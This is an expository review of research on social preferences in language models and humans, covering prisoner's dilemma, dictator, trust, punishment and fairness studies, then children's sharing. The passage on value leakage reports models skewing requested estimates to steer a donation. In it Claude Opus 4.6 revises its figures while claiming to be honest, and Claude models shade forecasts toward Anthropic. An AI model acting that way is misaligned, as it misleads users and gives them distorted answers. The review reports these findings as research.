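GPT-4o was much more cooperative than people, and it responded less to incentives. With T at 90 and S at 10, raising R from 45 to 75 and P from 15 to 30 increased the share of people who returned cooperation from 15% to 40%. GPT-4o's rate of returning cooperation rose only from 90% to 100%. Telling it that a point was worth $5,000 instead of $0.50 made little difference. It also cooperated far more than it expected others to, predicting that only 53% of first movers would cooperate.

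GPT-4o's behaviour depended on the wording of its instructions. With the original instructions for human participants, it cooperated after a defection 95% of the time instead of 2%. Lu and colleagues describe the two patterns as qualitatively similar, but a player who stops cooperating with defectors is very different from one whom anyone can exploit. Not all language models cooperate too much. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

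Describing GPT-4o as purely self-interested in the prompt didn't fix the problem, and it still returned cooperation nearly every time. The researchers tried only short descriptions of each preference, so a prompt with worked examples might have done better.

They then trained two versions of the model, a "rational" agent based on *homo economicus* and a "moral" agent based on *homo moralis* with a κ of 0.5. Each agent learned to reproduce the answers and calculations in 400 synthetic examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A computer made each example by drawing payoffs between 0 and 100 and calculating the best strategy under the agent's utility function. The calculation assumed that other players cooperate as often as people do, which is 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.

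In one example for the rational agent, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. If the agent cooperates first, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points. If it defects first, it expects 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. It should therefore cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. Even a purely selfish player sometimes cooperates first, because enough people cooperate in return.

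With many payoffs, a Kantian, an altruist and an inequity-averse player would make the same choices. The researchers therefore chose 80% of the examples from games where the target agent's best strategy differs from those of the other types, and drew the rest at random.

After training, Lu and colleagues estimated the weights that best fitted each agent's choices in all three games. They used a utility function with envy (α), guilt (β) and κ:

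| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Target for rational agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Target for moral agent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The moral agent's κ moved most of the way to its target, which is impressive for 400 examples. But the agent's guilt weight was still nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's, though its target was zero. The rational agent's guilt weight fell further, but its κ moved away from zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because π(x, y) and π(x, x) are then almost the same. They also warn that the weights summarise the model's behaviour and needn't correspond to anything inside it.

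### Beliefs that don't match actions

The agents also made choices that their stated beliefs couldn't justify. The rational agent always cooperated when moving first. In the game with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, it predicted that others would cooperate 50% of the time in response to cooperation and 47% in response to defection. Under those beliefs, the expected payoff was 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting.

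Lu and colleagues think their choice of examples caused this. They had included many games in which a selfish player should cooperate first, to distinguish the rational agent from other types. The model may have learned the rule "cooperate first" from these games instead of the calculation, which is the mistake that training on a utility function should prevent.

The failure was worse in the ultimatum game. When the proposer offered 15 points out of 100, the rational agent always refused, although refusing left it with only 10. No belief can justify refusing, because the responder already knows the offer. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted the same offer 54% of the time, and people accepted it 81% of the time. Training GPT-4o to be purely self-interested therefore made it play less selfishly in this case. The moral agent accepted only 2% of the time, although *homo moralis* should also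 accept.

The agents also did not keep the beliefs built into their training data, which put the share of first movers who would cooperate at 33%. The rational agent's estimate was 50% and the moral agent's was 85%. An agent that has learned the right preference can still act wrongly if it misjudges other people.

### Driverless cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next tested both agents outside the training games. They called one test the Moral Machine, though its questions came from surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016. The agent imagines riding in a driverless car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. GPT-4o and both trained agents always judged swerving to be the moral choice, so their moral judgements didn't reveal any effect of training.

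Their willingness to buy a car that always saves the most lives differed more. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Riding with a family member | Riding with a coworker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 27 | About 37 |
| GPT-4o before training | 66 | 71 |
| Rational agent | 20 | 88 |
| Moral agent | 66 | 67 |

The agents clearly changed, but the results don't show that they applied the utility functions to a new problem. Lu and colleagues interpret the rational agent's shift as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But *homo economicus* puts no weight on a family member or a coworker, so the companion shouldn't affect its answers. As a passenger, it should also want a car that protects its passengers, yet the rational agent's willingness to buy one was at most about 1. The moral agent's steady answers fit a rule that treats everyone alike, but GPT-4o's answers were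 almost as steady before training.

The pricing test involved two identical agents running competing firms for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two selfish firms that set prices once would charge 1.47, and firms that set prices jointly to maximise their combined profit would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs:

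| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least, which benefits customers, and reacted least to the prompt. But the Kantian term in the formula favours collusion, because a firm's owner would earn the most at 1.93 if the other firm copied her price. With a κ of 0.5, two such firms setting prices once would charge about 1.71. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' claim that pricing below the competitive level is consistent with a Kantian preference. Repeated play can change the 1.71 figure, but it gives a Kantian no obvious reason to charge less than a selfish firm.

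The formula favours high prices because customers aren't players in it. The moral agent may have learned something vaguer from its training, such as "be moral", which for a seller means keeping prices low. That might be a better value than the one the designers wrote into the formula.

### Moral rewards for a small language model

Lu and colleagues trained their agents to copy worked answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model chooses moves and receives a reward for each. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the standard game above. The model saw only each player's previous move.

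Its main opponent was tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, and in other runs two models learned against each other. The researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply recall textbook answers about the prisoner's dilemma. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model receives each round |
| --- | --- |
| Selfish | Its own points |
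| Deontological | −ξ if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own points, minus ξ if it defects after the other player cooperated |

Every version also included a penalty for answers that weren't legal moves.

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting whatever the other player does, because the model loses 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 3. This reward is the altruistic utility with w = 1. An agent that learned it perfectly would keep cooperating with a player who always defected.

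The deontological reward penalizes defecting against a player who has just cooperated, but it gives the model no reason to punish a defector, because both moves earn 0 after the other player defects. The combined reward adds the model's own points, which are 1 higher in the current round if it defects. The model therefore defects after a defection, but cooperates after cooperation if the penalty ξ is above 1. This comes closest to reciprocity, though the model retaliates out of self-interest rather than a wish to punish.

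Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned strategies that fitted their moral rewards. Models that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn that behavior when the researchers switched to a moral reward. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games with similar payoff tables.

*MoralReason* (2025), a paper on training models to reason morally, argues that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the models learned a general principle. This seems right, because a model could learn which cell of a payoff table to aim for without learning anything about how to treat people. The paper also criticises both Tennant and colleagues and Lu and colleagues for focusing mainly on the model's final choice rather than its reasoning. That objection fits Lu and colleagues less well, since their training answers include the calculations. Later work, such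 as Singh's *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), tests whether agents trained with moral rewards keep behaving well under pressure.

### A readable target chosen by designers

Tennant and colleagues argue that learning from human feedback hides an AI's values, because nobody states them. If developers write the values as a formula instead, anyone can read it and object to it. The developers can also change one of its weights without collecting thousands of new ratings.

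A formula also makes failures easier to find. Lu and colleagues wrote down exactly what the rational agent should value, so it clearly should have accepted 15 points rather than 10. If they had trained it on ratings of "sensible" play, they would have had more trouble deciding whether the refusal was a mistake. But someone has to check the trained agent against the formula, and in both of the new settings Lu and colleagues accepted behaviour that the formulas don't support.

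The main disadvantage is that the target is the designer's theory rather than something learned from people. Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5, five times the human estimate in their table. An AI needn't copy people's weights, and 0.5 may well be better than 0.1, but somebody has to justify the number to the people the AI will affect. The form of the equation is also open to doubt, since Fehr and Schmidt's model ranked poorly in Stanley and colleagues' experiment.

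Designers could choose the terms of the formula and estimate the weights from people's choices. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining rewards that designers specify with reward models learned from people. Both are reasonable compromises, but estimated weights can only cover motives that the designer thought to include. Designers might also reward something closer to empathy instead of weighting each kind of payoff.

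Any such formula also needs a number for each person's payoff. Games define these numbers, but a request for help with a letter to a landlord doesn't come with any. Tennant and colleagues concede that their method requires a reward for each environment, whereas human feedback can cover anything people write about. They hope that a language model will apply what it learns in one setting to others, since it can recognise similar actions from their descriptions. The pricing test shows that the outcome also depends heavily on who counts as a player.

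Finally, even a simple formula can have consequences its designers wouldn't expect. In one of Lu and colleagues' games, T is 90, R is 45, P is 15 and S is 10. If one player exploits the other, their payoffs average 50 points, which is more than the 45 each gets from mutual cooperation. In a version without cues about its identity, the moral agent always defected when moving first or after cooperation, and always cooperated after defection. This strategy is the reverse of reciprocity, but two players who both followed it would average 50 points, and it is the best strategy for a κ of 0.5 under the beliefs in the training data. A designer who had checked the formula only on the standard prisoner's dilemma would have expected the agent to cooperate.

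## How language models behave in tests of fairness and altruism

Any social preferences a typical language model has come from the text it learned to predict and from people's feedback on its answers. Few developers train models on an explicit formula for fairness. Researchers usually test for these preferences with games from economics.

### Giving

In the dictator game, most models give about half of the money, whereas people give 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, using ten neutral versions of the instructions and running each one ten times. They also varied the sum, the currency and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request). Most models typically split the money equally in all these conditions.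 When models departed from an equal split, they mostly gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, and only Qwen 2.5 showed much tendency to keep it.

The largest gifts don't fit the usual formulas. An inequity-averse dictator never gives more than half, and an altruistic one gives more than half only if she cares about the stranger at least as much as about herself. A simpler explanation is that a model has no use for money, so it loses nothing by giving it away. Einwiller and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest another, that models may treat fairness as the safe answer. The second explanation would fit the approval of equal splits that Niszczota and Antoniou found.

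All eight models are well over a year old, so newer ones may give different amounts. But the small models that people can download and run themselves don't match human giving either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, and none reliably came within 5 percentage points of the human average.

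Earlier studies had raised hopes that models would behave like people. In 2023, Horton proposed that economists use language models as simulated participants, and he replicated several classic findings, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes early work in which GPT-3 reproduced people's reactions to fairness in pricing and changed its choices predictably when the prompt gave it different social preferences. The levels of giving that Mei and colleagues reported for models in 2024 were close to the 46.4% that Zhang and colleagues later measured in Llama-3.1-8B.

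### Judging what is fair

Many goods can't be split, which makes them harder to divide equally than money. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people who had judged divisions of such goods. Each person imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and judged ten divisions. Each model answered every person's questions in the same order, which gave about 1,500 answers per model.

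In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate, and she receives a trophy and a jacket together worth $73 to her. Her share is proportional because it is worth at least $59, a quarter of the total. It is also envy-free if she values no other pirate's items at more than $73. Exact fairness is often impossible when items can't be split, so economists also use weaker standards. One requires that her envy of another pirate would disappear if she ignored a single item in his pile. Another requires that one extra item would bring her share up to at least a quarter of the total. A third requires that she gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself by dividing the treasure into four piles and taking the one she values least.

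Models and people ranked these standards in the same order, but most models accepted far fewer shares. When participants saw everyone's items and judged whether their own share was acceptable, people accepted 86% of shares that were proportional or met the second or third of the weaker standards. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the audit, accepted 19%, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 14%, and the much smaller Phi-4 accepted 69%. Across all questions, the models' answers matched people's between 55% and 67% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

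In another version, participants saw what each pile was worth to its owner and could swap with another pirate. People took fewer than half of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while every model took more than 80%. Many people also made some swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Models therefore look more generous than people when dividing cash but less generous when trading treasure, although the two studies tested different models.

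The wording of the question may explain part of this contrast. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three of the models. The reasoning often applied a standard of fairness when the models were asked whether a share was acceptable. When they were asked whether to swap, 65% to 97% of the reasoning concerned the model's own payoff, except where the division was already envy-free. A steady concern for other people should affect both decisions.

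Strict standards can also hurt the person a model negotiates for. Han and colleagues point out that the model might refuse a share the person would have accepted, leaving everyone worse off. They tried to correct the problem by training two smaller models on the human answers. Phi-4 mostly learned to give the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The audit drew its human answers mainly from the US and Canada and did not consider the pirates' needs or efforts, so it covers only some of what people mean by fairness.

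### Trust and reciprocity

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studied how much 20 models expect trustees to return in the trust game. The models included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human trustees return 37.2% of the tripled money on average.

The researchers wanted to measure what share each model expected trustees to return before any examples influenced it. They showed the model five past transactions and asked what share the next trustee would return. A computer then generated five new transactions in which trustees returned about that share, and the process repeated for 30 rounds. Suppose a model expects trustees to return 40%, but gives the five examples three quarters of the weight in its answer. If the first trustees return 90%, its answers will average 77.5%, then 68%, then 61%, and after ten rounds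 they will average within 3 points of 40%.

GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. Answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate values.

But the prompt asked each model to imagine being a researcher and predict someone else's decision, so these results measure expectations rather than reciprocity. GPT-4.1 is the only model whose behavior as the trustee Yan and colleagues report. It made its decisions after seeing one past transaction. Predictions based on its measured expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with its actual returns. The correlation was still 0.79 when the predictions assumed that GPT-4.1 initially considered every return rate equally likely, so most of their accuracy came from the transaction in the prompt. The method also assumes that a trustee returns the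 same share however much the sender risked, but a reciprocator would presumably return a larger share to a more trusting sender. In a study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o played the trustee and returned money far more often than people did.

In Zhang and colleagues' trust game, Llama-3.1-8B sent only 16.4% of its money, about a third of what people send, though it had given away nearly half in the dictator game. An altruist should give more in the trust game, because the experimenter multiplies whatever the sender passes on. The pattern would better fit an agent that dislikes having less than the other player and expects to get little back.

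Repeated games test reciprocity more directly. In the public goods game, people usually begin by contributing about half of their money, then contribute less as they see others hold back. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents, all running on the same model, play for ten rounds. Eight of eleven models began close to the human level, but none finished close to it, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. The contributions of a simple program that matched other players fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. The models' results agree with Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict people's first moves fairly well but their later reactions badly.

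### Costly punishment

Some people will pay to punish unfairness even when they aren't the victim. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,159 adults and 4,068 simulated participants, who together made 796,100 decisions. The simulated participants were four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) playing many different personas, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,068 separate people would.

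In each round, a dictator divided 30 points with a recipient while an observer with 10 points watched. The observer could give up a stated number of points, between 0 and 9, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. All four models punished the dictator more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

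People punished more when the division was more unequal, and less when punishing cost more. The models punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, but increased their punishment little for more unequal divisions. The price of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher.

Inequity aversion can't explain why models pay a high price to punish a 16–14 division. If punishing costs 6 points, an observer who starts 6 points behind the dictator and 4 behind the recipient ends up 10 behind the recipient and 4 ahead of the dictator. Her total shortfall is still 10 points, but she has lost 6 points and now has a lead to feel guilty about. The models behave more as if they followed a rule that any unequal division deserves punishment, which resembles the strictness Han and colleagues found.

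Liu and colleagues believe that something like emotion drives the punishment. Participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. For three of the four models, these ratings were more closely related to punishment than people's were. Asking for the ratings also made punishment more likely, and did so more for three of the models than for people. But these results don't require emotion, since a model that has just written −80 about a division may be more likely to write "punish" next simply because such a text would usually continue that way.

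Punishment also affected the models differently than it affects people. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, people contributed more to the public good when they could punish each other. When Bin Tareaf gave models the same option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, and they fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

### Is there a preference behind the behaviour?

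In the punishment game, o3-mini appeared committed to defending fairness, but it almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. If a model has a stable preference, different measures of it should roughly agree. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The first was a version of the implicit association test, which psychologists use to detect attitudes that people don't report. Each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under self-interest or other-interest. The models averaged 0.87 in the altruistic direction on a scale from −1 to 1. This mostly shows that they know what the words mean. Andric concedes that the test is closer to a vocabulary task than to the human version.

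For the second measure, models chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations, such as keeping a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move. They chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third measure was a questionnaire about their own altruism, and their average score was 77.5% of the maximum. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, by more than 5 points in 18 of the 24 cases.

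The 12-point gap is hard to interpret. A questionnaire score of 77.5% isn't a prediction that a model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time, so the two numbers could differ even if the model described itself accurately. The models were also advising a friend, so they gave up nothing themselves, and some altruistic options were bad advice, such as swimming out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help. The correlations between the measures are more useful because they don't depend on the scales matching. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic had only a weak tendency to make more altruistic choices (a correlation of 0.36), and with 24 models this could easily be chance. A model's description of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will choose.

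Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity when the prompt described it as generous with its activity when the prompt described it as selfish, and turned the difference into a signal that they could add or subtract. In the trust game, adding the signal raised the share the model sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8%. The signal had similar effects in the public goods and ultimatum games but hardly any on arithmetic puzzles. This is good evidence that one internal mechanism affects several kinds of social choice. The mechanism may not be altruism, though, because adding the signal also raised the lowest ultimatum offer the model would accept, whereas an altruist would accept any offer. The signal also came from persona instructions, so it may represent the role of a generous person rather than the model's own tendency.

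### When a donation depends on an estimate

A preference should also influence behaviour when nobody asks about it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers reversed this rule in half the cases. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would send the donation to the good cause half the time.

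The bias score is 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that led to the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 (a p of about 90%), and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16 (a p of 58%).

Models also differed in how openly they did this. Qwen3.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the good cause, while Claude models usually claimed in theirs to ignore the bet. In one example, an estimate above 40 million spots would have sent the money to the bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

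This is better evidence of a preference than giving away imaginary dollars, because the models sacrificed something the user had explicitly requested. But it isn't clear that the preference is altruistic. The bias was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked, so the models may be avoiding whatever outcome the prompt makes look bad. The sacrifice also falls on the user, who receives a worse estimate. Not all such biases favour good causes, either. Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user named another company.

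### Altruism in a society of agents

Most of these tests involve no more than a few players. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) simulates a city of 225 residents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. All the residents in a simulation run on the same model. They are best off when every neighbourhood is half full. But a neighbourhood that is more than half full is more pleasant than one that is less than half full by the same amount, which tempts residents to leave the emptier areas.

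Suppose a resident lives in a neighbourhood of 20 people, where each has a utility of 0.8. If she moves to one with 25, her utility rises to 0.98, but both neighbourhoods become slightly worse for everyone else, and total utility falls by 1.08. Moving back would lower her utility by 0.18 and raise the total by 1.08.

The researchers called a move altruistic if it raised total utility without raising the resident's own utility, and egoistic if it lowered total utility without lowering the resident's own. They also tested the effect of a public message board.

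| Model | Altruistic, no board | Altruistic, with board | Egoistic, no board | Egoistic, with board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 15% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the first three models are inherently altruistic, and that the others are egoists whom social norms can improve. The first three reached the best possible arrangement every time, but the instructions told every resident to consider total utility as well as their own, so a model could score well simply by following them. The percentages may also come from very few moves. Without the board, Gemini's figures were 53.8% altruistic and 38.5% beneficial to everyone, which would match 7 and 5 moves out of 13.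 No people played, so nobody knows whether a human city would do better or worse.

### Games that the models have read about

Economists have published many descriptions of these games and their results, and language models learn from such text, so a model that gives half may be repeating an answer it has read. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to a study in which groups of models settled on shared names, much as people do in a well-known experiment. If a model would behave the same way in either case, its play in the standard version of a game can't show whether it is remembering the experiment or taking part in it.

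The money is also imaginary, so a model loses nothing by giving away £5, whereas a person would have £5 less to spend. One way to address this is to measure something that a model actually uses up. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Measuring effort seems more promising than using hypothetical money, though it isn't obvious that effort is a sacrifice for a model in the way it is for a person.

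Researchers can disguise a game to make a model's memory of it less useful. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the payoffs and choices in unfamiliar terms, so that a model is less likely to recognise the dilemma. But the payoffs are the same, so a model can still recognise the game and give the answer it remembers.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test of whether a model is relying on memory. In one of Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. People in the ordinary game often refuse offers below about a third, so a model relying on memory would accept 33 or 37 points, while one that maximized its points would refuse both. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 refused nearly all offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. It was also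 the only model trained to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf considers the clearest case of a remembered threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points, when refusing would have given it 40.

These results show that most of the models weren't maximising their own points, but altruism could also explain some of the results. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, an altruist who gives the proposer's points a weight of w values accepting an offer of 33 at 33 + 67w and refusing it at 40. With w between about 0.10 and 0.14, she would refuse 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. An altruist with w above one third would even make the same choices as Qwen3-8B, though a habit of accepting everything is a simpler explanation. Three of ten models defected in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma even when they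 had nothing to gain by it. Memory of the ordinary game, where people often defect in the last round and profit from it, explains this result better.

An experimenter could separate altruism from memory in the ultimatum game by also changing what the proposer receives after a refusal. Suppose refusing an offer of 37 gave the responder 40 points and still left the proposer with 63. An altruist should refuse, because she would gain 3 points and the proposer would lose nothing. A model repeating a remembered threshold for acceptable offers would still accept.

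## How people acquire prosocial preferences

Young children's choices in economic games are clearer evidence than a language model's of where prosocial preferences come from, because the children can't be recalling published results. Children may inherit some of these preferences through evolution and learn others from their community's norms, and approval and punishment may strengthen both. Researchers disagree mainly about which preferences come from which source and when each appears.

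### What evolution could have supplied

An animal that gives food away should leave fewer offspring than one that keeps it, so altruism looks hard to evolve. The standard explanations are kin selection and reciprocity. In 1964, William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if:

r × b > c

Natural selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Help with a cost of 1 must therefore have a benefit of more than 2 for a sibling or more than 8 for a cousin. Reciprocity, which Robert Trivers analysed in 1971, doesn't require relatedness, because the recipient may help in return later. If each favour has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, helping leaves the helper better off on average when the chance that the recipient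 returns the favour is above one third.

Relatedness has the same place in Hamilton's rule as w has in the altruistic utility function, since an altruist helps if w × b > c. But the rule describes which genes spread, not what anyone wants. A mother who gives up sleep for her baby isn't calculating relatedness. She loves the baby, and genes that produce such love can spread because relatives share them. (Inborn rewards of this kind, or social drives, are central to a theory by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes.)

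Studies of how children share give some support to both kinship and reciprocity as explanations. In *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, Crittenden and Zes (2015) found that Hadza children may favour relatives, but most pairs who shared food did so reciprocally, whether or not they were related.

Kin selection and reciprocity don't easily explain why some children throw something away to avoid having more than others. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023), children as young as five did this. Each of the 120 participants, Finnish children aged 4 to 8, also had to divide five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger. The shares could be equal only if the child threw one eraser away. Kin selection would favour giving the spare eraser to the sibling, and reciprocity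 would favour giving it to the peer, who might reciprocate. The researchers found no sign that either theory explained the children's aversion to having more than others.

A third possibility is that genes and culture evolved together. Groups whose norms kept people cooperating did better than others, and people evolved to learn whatever norms their group had. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) draws two predictions from this. Societies should differ most when helping means giving something up, and the differences should appear when children start to adopt local norms.

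### Helping before anyone teaches it

Toddlers help strangers without being asked or rewarded. In a 2006 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, 18-month-olds watched an adult struggle with simple tasks, such as reaching an object he had dropped. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They rarely handed objects over when the adult didn't need help, so they weren't just passing things for fun. The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes similar helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at somewhat different rates.

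*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, and that a reward made no difference. This suggests that part of the human disposition to help is older than our species.

A toddler gives up very little by fetching a stick. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) tested whether 19-month-olds would give up food. A stranger dropped four pieces of fruit, one at a time, onto a tray beyond his reach. For half the infants, he stretched out his arm as if begging for each piece. For the other half, he threw the fruit down on purpose and only looked at it. He never asked for the fruit aloud, and he kept whatever the infants gave him.

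| | Infants who gave fruit when he reached for it | Infants who gave fruit when he didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 14 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Second experiment, just before a meal or snack | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The infants in the second experiment had gone about 2.2 hours without food, compared with 1.3 in the first, and they ate during more of the trials. Nine of them gave fruit to the reaching stranger, compared with 14 in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether hunger reduced giving. Of the 23 infants who gave him fruit across both experiments, 10 gave him all four pieces.

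Barragan and colleagues point out that about as many infants ate the fruit when the man dropped it as when he threw it. This counts against the possibility that infants thought dropped fruit still belonged to him, while thrown fruit was free to take. *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others* (Barragan and Meltzoff, 2021), a follow-up with 96 infants, found that infants also gave a begging stranger their own favourite toy or bottle. That is harder to explain as returning lost property, though the follow-up comes from the same laboratory, so it isn't an independent replication.

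Infants who help without being trained to may still have learned from experience, since by 19 months other people have fed and comforted them thousands of times. Barragan and colleagues found that infants gave more if they had siblings or came from cultural backgrounds that psychologists class as "interdependent", though they warn that the sample was small. More than half of the infants who saw the stranger reach for fruit gave him nothing, so any inborn disposition to share food is unreliable.

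### From keeping two sweets to sharing them

Children a little older than these infants can look much more selfish. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, asked 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 to make three choices about sweets for themselves and an anonymous partner. The table shows their choices when the partner came from the same school or playgroup, with the child's own payoff first:

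| | Age 3–4 | Age 5–6 | Age 7–8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose (1, 1) over (2, 0) | 9% | 22% | 45% |
| Chose (1, 1) over both (1, 0) and (1, 2) | 21% | 33% | 60% |
| Chose (1, 1) over (1, 0), but (1, 2) over (1, 1) | 43% | 28% | 16% |
| Gave the partner as little as possible every time | 22% | 22% | 14% |

Sharing in the first choice takes a lot of generosity. The child loses one sweet and the partner gains one, so an altruist shares only if her w is above 1. As in the dictator game, guilt makes a child share if her β is above 0.5.

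In the other two choices, the child receives the same amount either way, which helps to separate these motives. An altruistic child gives the partner as much as possible and so chooses (1, 2) over (1, 1). An inequity-averse child chooses (1, 1) both times, as most of the oldest children did. Between ages 3 and 8, these children seem to have acquired a dislike of unequal shares rather than a general wish for others to have more.

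The youngest group had only 23 children, and two of them (9%) shared. Random choices would also have put 25% of children in each of the middle two rows, and those aged 3–4 may have had no settled preference. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* reports how 250 children chose between (1, 1) and (1, 2). Among those aged 2.5 to 3.5, 52% chose the equal option, which is close to chance, compared with 67% of those aged 5.5 to 6.5.

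The infants and the Swiss children did different tasks, so their results don't establish that toddlers are generous and preschoolers are selfish. The infants saw a man in front of them reaching for food, while the Swiss children had to imagine a partner whom they couldn't see and who showed no need. Noticing that somebody needs help and deciding how many sweets each person should get may draw on different dispositions.

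### Being behind and being ahead

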